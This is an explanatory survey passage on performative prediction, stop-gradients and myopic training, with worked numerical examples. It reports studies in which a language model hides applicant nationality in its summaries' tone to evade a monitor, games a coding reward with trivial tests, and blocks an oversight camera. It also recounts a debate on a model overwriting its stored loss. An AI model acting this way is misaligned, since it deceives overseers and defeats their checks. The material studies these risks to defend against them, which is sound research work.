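Perdomo and colleagues study two training procedures with a built-in stop-gradient. In repeated risk minimization, the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, trains a new model on it to convergence, and deploys that one. Repeated gradient descent takes a single gradient step between deployments. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that repeated gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent with a stop-gradient on the world's response.

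Starting from 0.125, full retraining gives forecasts of 0.2375, 0.271, 0.281 and 0.284, closing 70% of the remaining gap to 2/7 each time. Gradient steps with a step size of 0.1 each close 14% of the remaining gap and reach 0.284 after 30 steps.

Training needs no explicit detach here, because backpropagation has no derivative for how depositors react. In Treutlein and Hudson's terms, the gradient is inside the expectation, meaning that training averages the gradients of the losses on observed outcomes. To include the influence term, training would have to differentiate the average loss, accounting for how the forecast changes the frequency of each outcome. That requires either an estimate of how people respond or a method that tries different forecasts and compares their scores.

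So the developer of a physics simulator has to remove the extra term, while in the newspaper's case the developer would have to do some work to add it.

### Why stable forecasts are accurate

Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, and so is logarithmic loss, which language models train on. Under such a rule, if the true probability is fixed, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting it.

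Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. If a forecast p equals the true probability q that it brings about, no other forecast scores better against that q, so p is stable. Conversely, if p scores best against the q it brings about, then p must equal q, because a strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to only one forecast.

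This result assumes that the model can output any probability for each case, but the simulated credit model of Perdomo and colleagues uses one set of parameters for all applicants. When such a model is stable, it achieves the lowest loss possible for its form on the data that results from its use, but its forecasts for particular applicants can still be wrong.

### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

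```
ε < γ / β
```

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β is a limit on how fast the gradient changes when the parameters or the data change. For squared error on a single probability, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the bank example, ε is 0.3.

They also show that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the steepest slope of the loss. In the bank example, this bound is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.16.

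The condition is less strict when the model doesn't affect part of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if half of the data are unaffected, the feedback on the other half can be twice as strong and still meet the condition.

Retraining can oscillate when a forecast strongly pushes the outcome in the opposite direction. Suppose a navigation app forecasts a traffic jam with probability p, and drivers avoid the road when p is high, so that the actual probability is q = 1.1 - 1.2p near the fixed point of 0.5. Full retraining from 0.6 gives 0.38, 0.64 and 0.33, each further from 0.5 than the last. If each update goes only halfway to the new estimate, the forecasts are 0.49 and 0.501. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small gradient steps starting near a fixed point converge to it whenever the slope of q there is below 1, however negative it is.

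Feedback that reinforces the forecast is harder to control. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Suppose people watch for 2 minutes because of the video's quality, plus 0.5 minutes for every minute predicted. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives predictions of 2, 3 and 3.5 minutes, which approach 4. If the feedback is 1.2 minutes per minute predicted, the predictions are 2, 4.4 and 7.3, and they keep growing.

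Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions restores convergence. In the second case, adding 0.4 times the squared prediction to the loss makes retraining settle at 10 minutes. That is too low, because people will watch for 14. But a video with half the quality gets a prediction of 5, so the platform still ranks videos by quality. Two consecutive updates are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. In the bank example, the forecasts are 0, 0.2 and 0.26, so each change is 0.3 times the last, and the bank can calculate the fixed point as 0.2/0.7 without more retraining.

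Anagnostides and colleagues are more pessimistic about strong feedback. They prove that once feedback slightly exceeds the threshold in Perdomo and colleagues' condition, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the parameters. They also warn that a stronger penalty can remove the stable points worth finding. The two results are compatible because in Hardt's basic model each prediction affects only its own outcome, while the hard cases have many parameters that affect one another and must stay within fixed limits.

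### When no forecast is correct

Some forecasts make themselves wrong by changing the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a Covid-19 forecast. If the forecast puts the chance of many infections above one half, the government imposes social distancing and few people are infected; otherwise the government does nothing and many are. No probability is therefore correct, and full retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

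Such jumps occur wherever an official acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

Farina and Perdomo solve the mathematical problem by picking at random among all the models deployed during training. They prove that this mixture is approximately stable if the developer trains with any standard online method, including gradient descent with suitable step sizes. They assume nothing about how people react. In the Covid example, retraining on all past outcomes instead of just the latest gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6, which approach 0.5 while the outcomes keep alternating.

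On average, no single alternative forecast would have done better on those outcomes. But each forecast of about 0.5 determines the outcome it is about, so it's of little use to someone who wants to know what will happen this time.

Boeken and colleagues prefer to forecast the outcome under each possible decision instead. For example, a forecaster can state the chance of many infections with distancing and without it, as climate scientists forecast temperatures for several emission scenarios. If the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision, both forecasts can be correct whatever the government decides.

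When forecasts guide a choice between actions, only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome. Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 10%, and a doctor picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to pick A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 5% for A and 10% for B leads the doctor to pick B and has an expected error of 0.09, and the false forecast for A is never tested. A stop-gradient would remove the reward for this false forecast, but it wouldn't correct it as long as the doctor keeps choosing B.

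### Can a better scoring rule replace the cut?

A forecaster who takes the influence term into account has a reason to misreport under every strictly proper scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a world where that is the only fixed point but a different forecast scores better. The world in their proof even dampens the forecaster's influence.

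In a world where every forecast comes true, a forecaster does best by choosing a confident forecast, because certain outcomes are easy to predict. Now suppose the outcome is pulled very slightly towards one fixed point, so that a forecast of p makes the true probability q = 0.9p + 0.06. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. But a forecast of 1 makes the true probability 0.96 and has an expected squared error of 0.04.

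Such cases are typical. At a fixed point the accuracy term is zero, so the forecast can be optimal only if the influence term is also zero. For squared error, that requires a forecast of exactly 0.5 or a world that does not react to small changes in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the world's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly at 0 or 1.

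For squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by the slope of the response times the forecast's distance from 0.5, unless that forecast is 0 or 1. In the bank example, the difference is 0.3 × 0.375, or 0.1125. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random linear worlds with five possible outcomes, of which 948 gave a result. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was above 0.138.

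With only two outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as desired. Under one such rule, the penalty for a small error grows in proportion to e^(30p), where p is the forecast. In the bank example, the best report is then 0.30 and the true probability is 0.29. However, this rule penalizes the same small error 3.3 million times as much near 0.75 as near 0.25, which leaves hardly any training signal for low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has the same defect, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found a class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a narrower model with two outcomes and audits.

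Boeken and colleagues avoid these limits by scoring only the inaccuracy, (p - q)². Estimating it requires two independent outcomes, y1 and y2, under the same forecast, because the product (p - y1)·(p - y2) then equals (p - q)² on average. Minimizing this estimate leads to 2/7 in the bank example, even with the influence term included. The method works for forecasts about many similar cases, such as patients who receive the same risk score, but not for a particular bank, which provides only one outcome.

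Having many forecasters also weakens the incentive. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market in which the published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports. A trader with little weight can barely affect the outcome, so it scores best by predicting it. If ten equal traders forecast the bank's failure, each reports 0.276, compared with 0.125 for a single forecaster and 0.286 at the fixed point.

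The market as a whole can still influence events. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a public price can become self-fulfilling when people treat it as shared knowledge and act on it. In elections, it can also be self-defeating if the favorite's supporters think victory is certain and stay home.

### Several fixed points, some of them harmful

The linear bank example has one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues give another version in which the true probability of a bank run is:

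```
q = p - 1.5·(p - 0.1)·(p - 0.6)·(p - 0.9)
```

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct once readers have reacted. With a stop-gradient, training goes to 0.1 if it starts from any forecast below 0.6, and to 0.9 if it starts from any above. The forecast of 0.6 is unstable because the slope of q there is 1.225, which is above 1, so small deviations grow.

The developer cannot tell from the training signal that 0.1 is the better result, because both forecasts are honest and have an expected squared error of 0.09. Yet a newspaper that happened to start at 0.65 would end up causing a bank run nine times out of ten.

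Without the stop-gradient, the outcome is worse. Expected loss is lowest, at 0.054, when the predictor announces a run with certainty, after which one happens with probability 0.946. The full gradient rewards the most predictable world, which here is one with a bank run. Scoring only the inaccuracy would make the three fixed points equally good, so it would neither favor the run nor rule it out.

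Oesterheld and colleagues write about oracle AI, a proposed kind of system that answers questions and doesn't act on its own. Treutlein and Hudson consider such a system safest when it forecasts only things it can't influence. If it can influence what it forecasts, they prefer a stop-gradient because the system's reports then match its beliefs and it doesn't select a fixed point to serve some other aim. They caution that even the search for a fixed point can have bad consequences. The guarantee is most useful when there is only one fixed point and people would be content with it.

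Other researchers see stability as second best. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that people who deploy a model usually want the lowest loss after the world has reacted to it, and that stability often serves as a substitute because it's easier to reach and check. The disagreement is partly about what the loss measures. If a road authority's loss measures the harm congestion causes, the authority has good reason to count the effect of its forecasts on traffic. A newspaper's squared error measures only how well its forecasts match events, so the newspaper could lower it by causing the bank runs it forecasts, without benefiting anyone.

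### The two loops side by side

| | Output that returns as an input | Forecast that people act on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What reacts | the input to later steps | the outcome, and sometimes the inputs |
| The target | stays fixed | moves with the forecast |
| What the extra gradient term rewards | outputs that help later predictions | outcomes that are easier to predict |
| Is that term present by default? | yes, in a differentiable rollout | no |
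| What training without it can guarantee | with separate parameters, the first forecast is its own best estimate | if training settles, the model is the best for the data it brings about |
| What remains | influence through shared parameters | influence on the world, and the choice of fixed point |

The first loop is easier to handle because its target is fixed. In the coin example, where step 1 encoded a coin's result in its forecast, step 1 had a single best forecast of 0 once it was detached, whatever step 2 did. In the bank example, the best forecast depends on the forecast already published, so we still have to find a fixed point after removing the influence term.

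Mathematically the two cases are closer than the table suggests. Both definitions use a loss F that depends on the parameters twice:

```
F(past, present)

myopic model:          past    = parameters that compute the earlier positions
                       present = parameters that compute the current position
performatively stable: past    = parameters that brought about the data
                       present = parameters that make the predictions

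in both cases:         θ* minimizes F(θ*, θ) over θ
without a cut:         θ* minimizes F(θ, θ) over θ
```

A myopic language model is thus the best predictor given the hidden states it produces, just as a stable forecaster is the best predictor given the world its forecasts produce.

The conditions for convergence match too. For a single parameter, small detached steps converge if the curvature of F in the present parameter, plus the cross-derivative between past and present, is positive. Wu and colleagues call a loss with the many-parameter version of this property forward-biased. The same test works for the bank forecast and for the b - 3x model, the two-step predictor that diverged under a detach:

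| | Bank forecast | b - 3x model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature in the present parameter | 2 | 4 |
| Cross-derivative | -0.6 | -6 |
| Sum | 1.4 | -2 |
| Detached training | converges | diverges |

Strong self-fulfilling feedback, as with the popular videos, fails the same test.

### When both loops run at once

A deployed sequential predictor can be in both loops. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) describes a shop that uses a model to forecast demand. The model predicts a shortage, the shop restocks early, and recorded sales stay level. The model then takes those sales as its next input, and a later version trains on them. Both versions may treat demand as naturally steady, even though sales stayed level because the shop restocked early. In the same way, if a hospital prevents a crisis that its model predicted, the warning will look like a false alarm in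 the record.

Detaching the model's earlier forecasts has no effect on this loop. The forecasts return through the measured values they influence, and the training code can't distinguish those values from other measurements. Teacher forcing doesn't help either, because the "true" values it supplies already include the reaction to the forecasts.

Decisions can also prevent data from being collected. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a lender that has repayment records only for the loans its earlier model led it to approve. A new model trained on those records has no data on whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

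Hardt's analysis suggests that a steady supply of human text can keep language models stable when they also train on the output of earlier models. Suppose a word makes up 10% of human text and 30% of the first model's output, and each new training set is half human text and half output from the latest model. With unlimited data, the word makes up 20%, 15% and 12.5% of the next three models' output, approaching the human rate. If all the training text came from models, the rate would stay at 30%.

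With limited data, each round also adds sampling error, which the next model learns as if it were part of the language. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies how the resulting uncertainty carries over from one retraining to the next, including in language-model systems that change their own future training data. It treats how strongly the model affects the data as a quantity to estimate, because a developer needs it to work out how far the current model may be from the stable one.

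Xie and colleagues propose that organizations store, along with the resulting series, at least the model version, the forecast, the rule that turned it into an action, the action taken and any human override. From this record, the shop could see that an early order preceded the level sales, but not what sales would have been without the order. Working that out would require further assumptions about customers or an experiment, such as leaving some orders unchanged.

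## When does the incentive survive a stop-gradient?

A stop-gradient removes one derivative from backpropagation. Training can reward an output for its later effects in other ways, for instance by trying many outputs and reinforcing those with the best results. A model can also come to influence what it predicts when nothing in training rewards it for doing so. The evidence for these cases varies a lot:

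| How influence can persist | Does training reward it? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradients | yes | proof, and experiments with language models |
| Selection between learners | yes, if their data respond to them | experiments in small simulations |
| Learned scores for sampled forecasts | yes | mathematical argument, and one small experiment |
| Retraining on influenced data | no | arguments, and one simulation |
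| Unexpected generalization | no | arguments only |

### Credit without a derivative

In reinforcement learning, a model samples outputs and learns from the rewards that follow. Ordinary backpropagation stops at a sampled word, but a policy gradient doesn't need a derivative there. For two sampled outputs, a1 and a2, with rewards r1 and r2, the estimate is:

```
(r1 + r2) · ∇ log p(a1)  +  r2 · ∇ log p(a2 | a1)
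```

Here ∇ log p(a1) is the direction to move the parameters to make a1 more likely. The estimate is correct on average because the derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p, and each output is sampled with probability p, which supplies the factor p. The later reward r2 is only a number in this formula, but it multiplies the first output's gradient, so the first output gets credit for anything it did to raise r2.

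Suppose a model answers two questions in a row. On the first, answer A earns 0.6 on average and answer B earns 0.4. The second question then earns 0.2 after A and 0.9 after B, perhaps because B contains a useful hint. If the model currently picks A half the time, the average gradient on A's score (the number that sets its probability) is:

```
with both rewards:     0.25 · (0.8 - 1.3) = -0.125
with own reward only:  0.25 · (0.6 - 0.4) = +0.05
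```

When training uses both rewards, it makes the better first answer less likely. Detaching a1 before the second step reads it changes neither figure. To remove the later reward, the developer has to replace (r1 + r2) with r1 in the formula. This replacement is the counterpart of a detach and, like a detach, leaves the influence through shared parameters in place.

### A loan decision in two steps

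*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this change on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one experiment, the model first summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then read only its own summary and accepted or rejected the loan. A second model monitored the summaries and penalized any reference to nationality.

The applications were synthetic. The correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one -1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4. The setup resembles the coin example, in which only the first step had access to the coin's result and the second step needed it.

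With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also counted towards the summary, and the model scored above 0.4. When each step received only its own reward, the model scored about 0.4. The monitor found almost nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the other model's barely changed.

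The ordinarily trained model had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The model wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application described her as Welsh, but that she had very little disposable income when it described her as English.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the model to hide nationality in the tone. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They suggest that the model tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

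They also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and asked it to decide. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the slant didn't depend on the reader's training. Later, the trained model did much better than the copy, which means its two steps had adapted to each other.

In a second experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. After about 500 updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model used a cruder trick on a sorting problem. It tested the same already sorted list ten times and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. With separate rewards, it wrote code that sorted the list.

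### When a step's own reward contains the future

A model that learns only from immediate rewards may be useless for long tasks, so the full method in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") adds an overseer's estimate of how helpful each action will be later. The overseer must not base this estimate on what happened afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues showed why in the loan task. They had a frozen model read each summary and make the decision, then made the result part of the summary's own reward. The hidden nationality returned because the summary's reward now included the outcome of the decision, even though the training code still credited each step only with its own reward. An overseer could make the same mistake by using a prediction market to rate the summaries, since traders might notice the slant and bet on a high reward.

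The main objection to separate rewards is that they can make the model perform worse. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the method would find the best possible strategy if the overseer's estimates were perfect, but real overseers miss good strategies that they don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. The model also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

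### Selection between learners

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what happens when the versions can affect the data they are scored on. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it did not exist, and they show that a change in the training method can reveal it.

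In the first test, a model makes two forecasts at every step. Both targets average 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if the second forecast is above 0.5, the first target is exactly 0 at the next step instead of random. If both targets have a variance of 1, a model that always forecasts 0 has an expected loss of 2 per step, while one that keeps its second forecast just above 0.5 has a loss of about 1.25.

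Ordinary gradient descent left the second forecast near 0, because the gradient at each step doesn't include the lower loss at the next step. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters, and randomly varies the settings. A learner whose second forecast happened to rise above 0.5 could have a lower loss and be copied. In large populations, the learners often ended up making the distorted forecast.

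The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Cooperated last time | Defected last time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates now | 0 | -1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | -0.5 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The learners were trained only on the current reward, so they should defect. They did so when trained with an ordinary policy gradient, but they often cooperated when trained with population-based training, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying.

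Krueger and colleagues propose two reasons why selection can favor cooperation. Selection can act over several steps, so it can favor a learner that gives up reward now for more later. It can also pick up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too and so tends to have a good reward. To test the first reason, they replaced the population with an outer policy gradient on the rewards summed over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

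Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place. This returned behavior in both tests to nearly normal, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with only ten learners and copying after every step.

Context swapping had little effect on how much recommenders changed their audiences in a more complex simulation of a news site. In this simulation, recommending an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked their recommendations came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and drove away some types of user sooner. Better accuracy alone doesn't explain this, because above 60% accuracy the population-trained recommenders caused larger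 changes than ordinary ones with the same accuracy. The simulated audiences had become different from one another, so a recommender suited to one was not necessarily suited to the next one it was swapped into.

These environments are deliberately simple, and the researchers built the influence into them. Selection on archived data can't reward a model for changing the world, because the model's outputs don't change the archive. But it can still reward a model for outputs that improve its later ones. A team that trains 20 weather models with detached forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest seven-day error will favor any model whose early forecasts happen to be useful inputs for later ones. Choosing once among 20 models is weak selection pressure compared with thousands of gradient updates, but population-based training repeats the choice and copies the chosen models' parameters each time.

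Treutlein and Hudson similarly argue that a search over learning methods will favor those that take their own influence into account, if it ranks methods by their total loss over a long period. They did not test this.

### Learning the score of each forecast

Suppose the newspaper in the bank example publishes forecasts at random for many similar banks and records the average loss for each forecast. The average will be about 0.194 for the misleading forecast of 0.125 and 0.204 for the accurate forecast of 0.286, so the newspaper will choose 0.125. Treutlein and Hudson point out that learning a value for each sampled forecast, as the newspaper does here, leads to the score-maximizing forecast, and that a policy gradient does too.

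The newspaper's averages include each forecast's effect on depositors, because they count only the outcomes that followed that forecast.

Learning this way is slow when the influence is weak. The newspaper would need to try each of the two forecasts on about 5,200 banks before the difference of 0.010 was twice its sampling error, whereas about 57 outcomes would be enough to show that a forecast of 0.125 is too low. It is faster when the influence is stronger. In the bank-run example with three fixed points, about 340 trials of each forecast would show that announcing that a run is certain scores better than an accurate forecast of 0.1.

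Krueger and colleagues found a related effect in their prisoner's dilemma using Q-learning, which records an average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner still cooperated most of the time, even though they gave no weight to future rewards and used no population.

This happens because a learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and then -0.5 for each further defection. Its average reward for defecting soon falls below its average for cooperating, and it switches back. The average for each action depends partly on what the learner usually did just before.

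However, the effect appeared only when Krueger and colleagues began each run as if the learner had just cooperated, with one bad experience of defecting already in its memory. Otherwise, the learner always learned to defect. With context swapping, none of the runs ended in mostly cooperative behavior.

### Drift through retraining

A predictor can also shape its data when nothing in training rewards it for doing so. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a forecasting system designed to be accurate ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* lists two of the problems in the story, self-fulfilling forecasts and a gradual push towards a more predictable world.

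Demski gives a simple case in the comments on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019), a reply to the story. Someone often asks the system what they will do and then tends to do what it predicts. Their behavior becomes more regular, the system learns the pattern, and the pattern becomes stronger.

For example, suppose an office worker's taste leads them to choose coffee 51% of the time, but they happen to drink tea on 11 of the 20 workdays in the first month. The system predicts tea because it was more common. Each later month, the worker follows the prediction on a share of days equal to tea's share the month before, and otherwise chooses by taste. Tea's share rises from 55% to 77%, 88% and 94%. The system only predicts the more common drink, yet the worker ends up with a habit that goes against their slight preference for coffee. If coffee had been ahead in the first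 month, the habit would have been coffee.

Demski sees no sharp distinction between stumbling on a self-fulfilling prediction and searching for one. The system and the worker together perform a kind of optimization that neither performs alone. If the system learns to anticipate the trend, it may predict the final habit early and bring it about sooner. Other situations may never settle, so the predictions keep changing.

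The best reply is that training doesn't steer such drift toward easier data. Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) explains why ordinary supervised training does little to reinforce manipulation of later data. Suppose part of a network makes one answer slightly worse in order to make the next question easier. Training weakens that part because of the worse answer, then strengthens whichever parts answer the next question well, even if they did nothing to make it easier. Manipulation can survive if the same parts both make the question easier and answer it well, but Demski describes this as fragile. Reinforcement learning is different because it credits earlier outputs for later rewards.

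This argument is informal, and the essay asks whether anyone can make it precise. Treutlein and Hudson prove the narrower result that if a forecaster trains on the average of its past losses and its forecasts settle on a value between 0 and 1, that value is a fixed point. This rules out settling on a misleading forecast like 0.125 for the bank, but it doesn't prevent the tea habit, because the worker does drink tea on most days.

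The news simulation offers some experimental support for drift. Recommenders trained by ordinary gradient descent also changed their users' interests, though more slowly than recommenders trained with population-based training. Because the simulation was built so that recommendations change users, it shows how drift could develop but not how common it is on real sites.

### What a trained model might still aim for

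A model that learned to forecast from data it can't influence could still behave differently once people act on its forecasts. As with myopic training, giving a model the right incentives doesn't guarantee that it will learn the right aims. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge this limit.

The commenters on John_Maxwell's post disagree about how likely this is. Lukas Finnveden argues that if a model's predictions affect its training data, enough search will favor a model that looks for self-fulfilling predictions, because those come true. He expects much less of this if the developer trains the model on data it can't affect and then freezes it. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training method matters too.

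To use its influence deliberately, a model would also have to recognize that its own output is the cause. John_Maxwell expects a predictor to treat itself like any other object in the world, because it has no special access to its own code. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger disagrees. He argues that if the data contain enough information about the predictor, it has to model its own behavior. His reasoning is that training favors simple models, and reusing the existing prediction machinery to model itself is simpler than learning a second copy.

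In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai raises the more extreme worry that a model might come to care about the loss itself, as a number stored in a computer. Such a model would give good answers as long as that was the easiest way to lower the number, but might overwrite the stored number or the correct answer if it could. Hubinger replies that training tends to produce simpler goals, just as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA, which would require a complex model of the world. Wei Dai answers that with varied data and enough further training, a model that cared about the stored loss would do better than one with a simpler goal.

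No experiment here tests these claims directly. The closest is a small game from Farquhar and colleagues, in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees this, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. They took an agent that always blocked the camera and retrained it with immediate rewards and an overseer's approval. The agent stopped blocking the camera, so this kind of training can remove an unwanted strategy as well as avoid teaching it.

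However, it worked because blocking the camera earned less approval than the intended move. Training doesn't favor one output over another when both are equally good. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well, a model that preferred bank runs for some unrelated reason could forecast 0.9 every time without losing accuracy.
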